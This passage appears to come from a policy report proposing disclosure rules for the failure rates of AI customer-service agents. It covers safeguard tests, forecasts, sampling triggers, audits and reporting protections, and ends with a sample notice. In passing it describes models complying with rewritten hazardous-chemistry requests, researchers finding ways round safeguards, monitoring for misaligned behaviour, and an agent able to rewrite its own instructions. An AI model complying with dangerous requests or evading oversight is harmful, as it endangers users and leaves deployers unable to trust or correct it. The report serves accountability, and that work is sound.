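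In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers compared four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Either test alone would have hidden an important difference. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. They describe this as a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation.

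OpenAI's published report on o1 is a precedent because it gave results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that few other companies did this. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Meta's versions "without guardrails" still refused some requests. A rule would therefore have to define "without safeguards". Bowen and colleagues suggest that a model without safeguards should at least comply with every request it is capable of fulfilling.

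Even a clear pair of results does not show how much risk remains when the system is in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by major AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to estimate that risk from safeguard tests.

### A forecast registered before release

A supplier could also publish a forecast of its agent's failure rate before release, so customers can later compare it with the real rate. Williams and colleagues call this a "checkable forecast". The supplier has to use the same grader before and after release.

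A supplier that finds no failures in testing should still forecast some in production. When Williams and colleagues compare rates, they add half a failure to each count, so K failures in N replies become a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). For the invented supplier, this gives 0.5/3,001, or about 0.017%. The supplier could then forecast about 330 harmful answers a month, with an upper limit of 2,000 from the 0.1% bound. The actual figure of 8,000 is 24 times the central forecast.

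That upper limit accounts only for chance variation and assumes that real conversations resemble the tests. OpenAI's forecasts, which used far better data, generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A cautious supplier might therefore raise its upper limit fivefold, to 0.5%. But the agent's real rate of 0.4% would then fall within the forecast, and the supplier would not have to report it. The rule should require both a forecast with its full uncertainty and a separate maximum rate above which the supplier must notify customers.

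A forecast also covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. Williams and colleagues addressed this by registering a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their later audit of real conversations found none. A supplier could make a similar prediction if it also commits to looking for such behaviour.

In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial or to change its main outcome after seeing the data. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of trials on the American registry rose by 73% between May and October 2005.

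Registration may also have changed what researchers report. Among large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Other things changed over the same period, so the comparison does not prove that registration was the cause.

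Compliance has been much less impressive. American law requires many trials to report results within a year of completing their main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 properly registered trials.

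An AI register would likewise need somebody to check it and penalise suppliers that ignore it. Insurers could take the role the journals did by refusing to cover an agent without a registered forecast. AI forecasts are easier to check in that the results arrive within weeks and the supplier already holds the logs. But an agent can change after release, so the supplier can blame any forecasting error on the change. Each forecast should therefore name the version it covers, and a substantial update should require a new forecast.

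### A trigger based on production data

Suppose the supplier checks a random sample of 5,000 conversations each week and has set its maximum failure rate at 0.1%, the upper bound from its test. The invented agent would produce about 20 failures in such a sample, giving an estimated rate of 0.4% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24% to 0.62%. The whole interval is above 0.1%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess.

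The smallest count that puts the whole interval above 0.1% is 11. The table compares this trigger with looser and stricter ones. A false alarm is a notice about an agent whose true rate is exactly 0.1%. Waiting times include the week of the notice.

| Failures in 5,000 that trigger a notice | False alarms at a true rate of 0.1% | Average wait at 0.4% | Average wait at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost every week | 1 week | 1 week |
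| 8 | About 7 a year | 1 week | 1.3 weeks |
| 11 | About one every 17 months | 1 week | 2.4 weeks |
| 20 | Practically never | 1.9 weeks | More than 5 years |

A trigger of one failure would produce so many notices that deployers would stop reading them. A trigger of 20 would avoid false alarms, but an agent that failed at twice the maximum rate could run for years without triggering a notice. Eleven is a reasonable compromise. The supplier could also add up the failures from four weeks of samples and send a notice at 30, which would catch a rate of 0.2% about 95% of the time.

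People have to confirm the failures before counting them. An automatic grader as accurate as the one in the audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash would wrongly flag about 42 harmless conversations in each sample, almost four times the trigger. Reading all 5,000 conversations at a minute each would take 83 hours. Reading only the flagged ones is much faster, but the supplier must also read some of the others to find out how many failures the grader misses.

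A total count is a poor way to detect rare but severe failures. The hypothetical agent gives a harmful answer about medicines in one of every 5,000 conversations, so there is a 37% chance that a weekly sample contains none. The supplier should take a separate sample of conversations about medicines. It should also send a notice as soon as it confirms a single answer that could put someone in hospital.

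Suppliers could game a numerical trigger. A supplier that ran only 300 tests would have an upper bound of 1%, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.4% would never exceed it. Customers or the rule should therefore set the maximum rate, instead of deriving it from the supplier's own test. A supplier could also draw a second sample if the first contained too many failures. At a true rate of 0.2%, it would have a 58% chance of staying below 11 failures on one attempt and an 83% chance of doing so on at least one of two. To prevent this, an auditor or an automatic process should choose which conversations to sample.

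A disclosure rule can rely on a judgement about importance instead of a numerical threshold. According to *SEC Adopts Controversial New Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*, a law firm's note, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set no numerical threshold for the serious cyberattacks that companies must disclose, because it thought some consequences, such as damage to a company's reputation, were too hard to quantify. Charnock and colleagues discuss another trigger that relies on judgement, under which a developer updates its report whenever a change invalidates its published argument that a model is safe. They acknowledge that this depends on developers monitoring themselves, and recommend a report at least every 90 days in any case.

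The two approaches work well together. A supplier that reaches 11 failures would have to send a notice whatever it thinks of them, and one with fewer would still have to report anything a customer would obviously want to know.

### When the clock starts

The SEC's cyberattack rule also offers a precedent for deadlines. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a company must disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering the attack. The SEC's fact sheet, *Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures; Final Rules*, adds that the company must make this decision "without unreasonable delay". Cooley notes that a company may delay disclosure only in rare cases, where publishing the details could seriously endanger national security or the public.

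This arrangement gives a company time to understand an attack before alarming investors, but it would be too slow for dangerous advice. Suppose the supplier's engineers confirm the failures on a Thursday and managers decide a week later that the failures are material. Disclosure would be due four business days after that, on the following Wednesday, 13 days after the engineers confirmed the failures. By then the agent would have given about 170 more harmful answers about medicines.

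With a numerical trigger, the reporting period can start when the count reaches 11, because managers have nothing left to decide. A sensible rule would require notice of a danger to health on the same day and of other failures within two working days.

Some early notices will contain mistakes, as suppliers may object, so a first notice should need only the version, the number and kinds of failures, and any urgent precautions. The cause can follow later. A mistaken notice about refund deadlines causes some embarrassment and a few hours' work, but a mistaken order to switch off the agent could do deployers much more harm. The supplier should therefore separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects.

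### Who sees how much

Under European medicine rules, patients get a leaflet, doctors can read a longer summary of the product's characteristics, and the regulator has the full file. A disclosure rule for AI agents could similarly give different readers different amounts of detail.

| Recipient | What it has to decide | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to rely on the agent's answers | Version, forecast and actual failure rates, subjects not tested | At release and every 90 days |
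| Deployers | Whether to use the agent, and with which settings | Full test record, failures by subject, results with and without safeguards | Before signing; then on the deadlines above |
| Insurers | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | The same, with failed runs, complaints and the name of the underlying model | Before cover starts; then as the policy requires |
| Regulators | Whether other people are at risk and whether the supplier's claims are true | Anything above, with transcripts and details of safeguards on request | On the deadlines set by statute |

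Some critics of disclosure laws have a point when they argue that people ignore long notices. Few shoppers will read even a short one before asking about a refund, so the public version should fit in a paragraph, and shoppers should not have to depend on it. Deployers and insurers need the details most, because they can switch the agent off, demand a repair or charge more. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, calls for ways to explain test results to both business users and the people affected while protecting proprietary information.

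A more serious concern is that criminals could use the information, but a rule can exclude instructions. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that companies reporting an attack should leave out technical details that could impede the repair. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving approved government bodies full results on dangerous capabilities and telling the public at least whether a model crossed a stated threshold.

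The risk is much smaller for ordinary mistakes. Trout and colleagues point out that figures such as how often a model invents facts neither help attackers nor identify anyone. A notice saying that a retailer's agent gets 2% of refund questions wrong would not help anyone steal from the retailer, but one that included the exact wording that makes the agent pay might.

The division between public and confidential information matters even more for models that developers use only inside their own companies, because outsiders have no production failures to observe. Charnock and colleagues list disclosures about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four of them:

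- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details. The proposal is meant for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the last item would also suit the invented supplier. If that supplier's agent can rewrite its own instructions, a deployer would want to know whether anyone checks the changes.

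### Checking what the supplier reports

A supplier that writes its own test, grades the answers and reports the result could be wrong or dishonest at any stage. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This risk deters developers somewhat, but only if somebody eventually compares the record with the facts.

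The largest developers can give evaluators full access. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models. Few customer-service suppliers could afford a similar assessment.

A spot check takes much less work. Suppose the supplier reports no failures in a sample of 5,000 conversations that actually contains 20. An auditor who regrades 500 of the conversations, chosen at random, has an 88% chance of including at least one failure. At a minute each, this takes a little over eight hours. The auditor must choose from the complete log, because the supplier could otherwise leave out the bad conversations. The auditor must also use the same definition of harm as the supplier, or the two may merely disagree about a borderline answer.

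The supplier can also prove, without showing its records to anyone, that it has not altered them. It runs the test file through a program that produces a short code, known as a hash, and gives the code to an outside registry. If anybody later changes even one word of the file, the program produces a different code. This protects trade secrets but shows only that the file is unchanged. A supplier could still submit one clean run and withhold 19 bad ones, so it should register each test before running it.

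### Protection for people who report

In American aviation, people can report their own mistakes without giving the authorities evidence to use against them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it confidential reports of dangerous situations, including ones they caused. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. Reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because NASA does not regulate pilots, while the FAA can suspend their licences.

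A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone found to have broken a rule in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation and investigate it using evidence from other sources.

Trout and colleagues regard aviation reporting programmes as highly effective and propose a similar voluntary database for AI. A body without regulatory powers, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would run it. Companies, employees and insurers could report anonymously.

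To avoid giving careless companies an amnesty, an AI rule could copy the limits in aviation and refuse protection to a supplier that hid a known danger or reported only after someone was hurt. A regulator can reassure a pilot by promising not to suspend a licence, but an AI supplier's main fear is being sued by an injured customer, which the regulator cannot prevent. A statute could encourage reporting by barring claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them get the facts they need from the logs and test results behind it.

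Outside researchers also need protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find ways round a model's safeguards have no safe and reliable way to tell its developer, although developers can usually fix the problem once they know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the kind of reporting system that cybersecurity built decades ago. A supplier could start by publishing an address for reports and promising not to sue researchers who test its agent in good faith.

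### Pooled incident data

Suppose ten suppliers build agents on the same model, and each finds one answer that states the wrong dose for the same medicine. Each might treat it as an isolated mistake, but anyone who saw all ten reports would suspect the model.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared incident database. Each entry would describe the system and its underlying model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the parties involved and any known cause, with redacted transcripts where available. The database would also need to include the number of conversations each agent had held, because ten failures in a thousand conversations call for a different response than ten in a billion.

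Cyber insurers kept their claims data to themselves for years, until several large ones formed a data-sharing company called CyberAcuView in 2021. Trout and colleagues, who recount this history, expect AI data to be easier to pool, partly because it goes out of date within months and so gives its owner less of an advantage. In the United States, a federal statute lets insurers pool claims data, so competition law is not the main obstacle there.

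Trout and colleagues doubt that developers can be persuaded to report near misses to a voluntary database when doing so could damage their reputation. They also note evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, in a rule modeled on the SEC's for cyberattacks. They report reviewers' concern that one reporting form for every industry would be either too vague or too burdensome. As a compromise, they propose recording general kinds of agent failure and leaving the details to each industry's existing reporting systems.

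### Who could write the rule

Legislators can require disclosure from suppliers that would never volunteer it, and only they can limit the use of reports in court. But statutes are slow to change, and political support can disappear. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal to abandon detailed climate disclosures and return to more general principles. Although it concerns climate rather than AI, the proposal suggests that a detailed federal rule on AI failure rates would face resistance.

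Insurers can act through their application forms and policy terms. Trout and colleagues recommend that ACORD, which publishes standard insurance forms, and the Lloyd's Market Association develop common application forms for AI cover, as well as templates for reporting incidents and claims. With a common form, suppliers wouldn't have to answer the same question in several different ways, and insurers could compare the answers. But insurers competing for business can drop the difficult questions, which Trout and colleagues think happened in cyber insurance. In their view, earlier minimum requirements could have spread multi-factor authentication sooner and reduced the ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

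Standards bodies are better placed to define terms such as "harmful answer" and "without safeguards", and to specify how to draw a sample. They usually work slowly too, although according to the OECD article, a "Zero Draft" project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology aims to speed up the process. Companies don't have to follow a standard unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires it.

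A customer and a supplier can agree on a disclosure clause now and tailor it to the customer's business. A large pharmacy chain could insist on weekly figures for questions about medicines, but a shop with two employees will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

The most practical division of responsibility would be for standards bodies to define the measurements, insurers and large customers to demand them, and legislators to require reports of serious dangers and protect those who report them. Insurers and customers can start before the legislation passes.

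### A model disclosure

On day 12 after release, the invented supplier could send its deployers and its insurer this notice:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service agent, version 2.1. We have not changed it since release. We are asking the developer whether the underlying model has changed. |
| Urgent action | We blocked questions about medicines today. Please contact anyone who has asked your agent about a medicine since release. We will send you the conversations we have found. |
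| Test before release | No harmful answers in 3,000 independent conversations, run once. Our staff wrote them about orders, refunds and deliveries. We did not test questions about medicines. |
| Meaning of "harmful" | An answer that could cost a customer money or endanger someone's health if they followed it. |
| Registered forecast | About 1 harmful answer in 6,000 conversations. We promised to notify you if the rate exceeded 1 in 1,000. |
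| Result in production | 20 harmful answers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 1 in 250. The 95% interval is 1 in 410 to 1 in 160. Our staff confirmed each one. |
| Likely total so far | Between 2,000 and 5,000 harmful answers in about 800,000 conversations. |
| Kinds of failure | We read 200 harmful answers from the logs: 190 concerned refunds or deliveries and 10 concerned medicines. Some gave adult doses for children. |
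| Effect of the block | In a new test of 300 questions about medicines, the agent gave 9 dangerous answers without the block and none with it. Up to 1% could still get through. |
| Cause | Not yet known. Customers may ask about refunds more often than our testers did. |
| What we need from you | Complaints about wrong answers, and details of any filters or settings you have changed. |
| Outside check | An independent auditor will choose and regrade 500 of the 5,000 conversations by day 19. |
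| Next update | Day 19, or the same day if we find another danger to health. |
| Legal position | This notice does not admit liability. |
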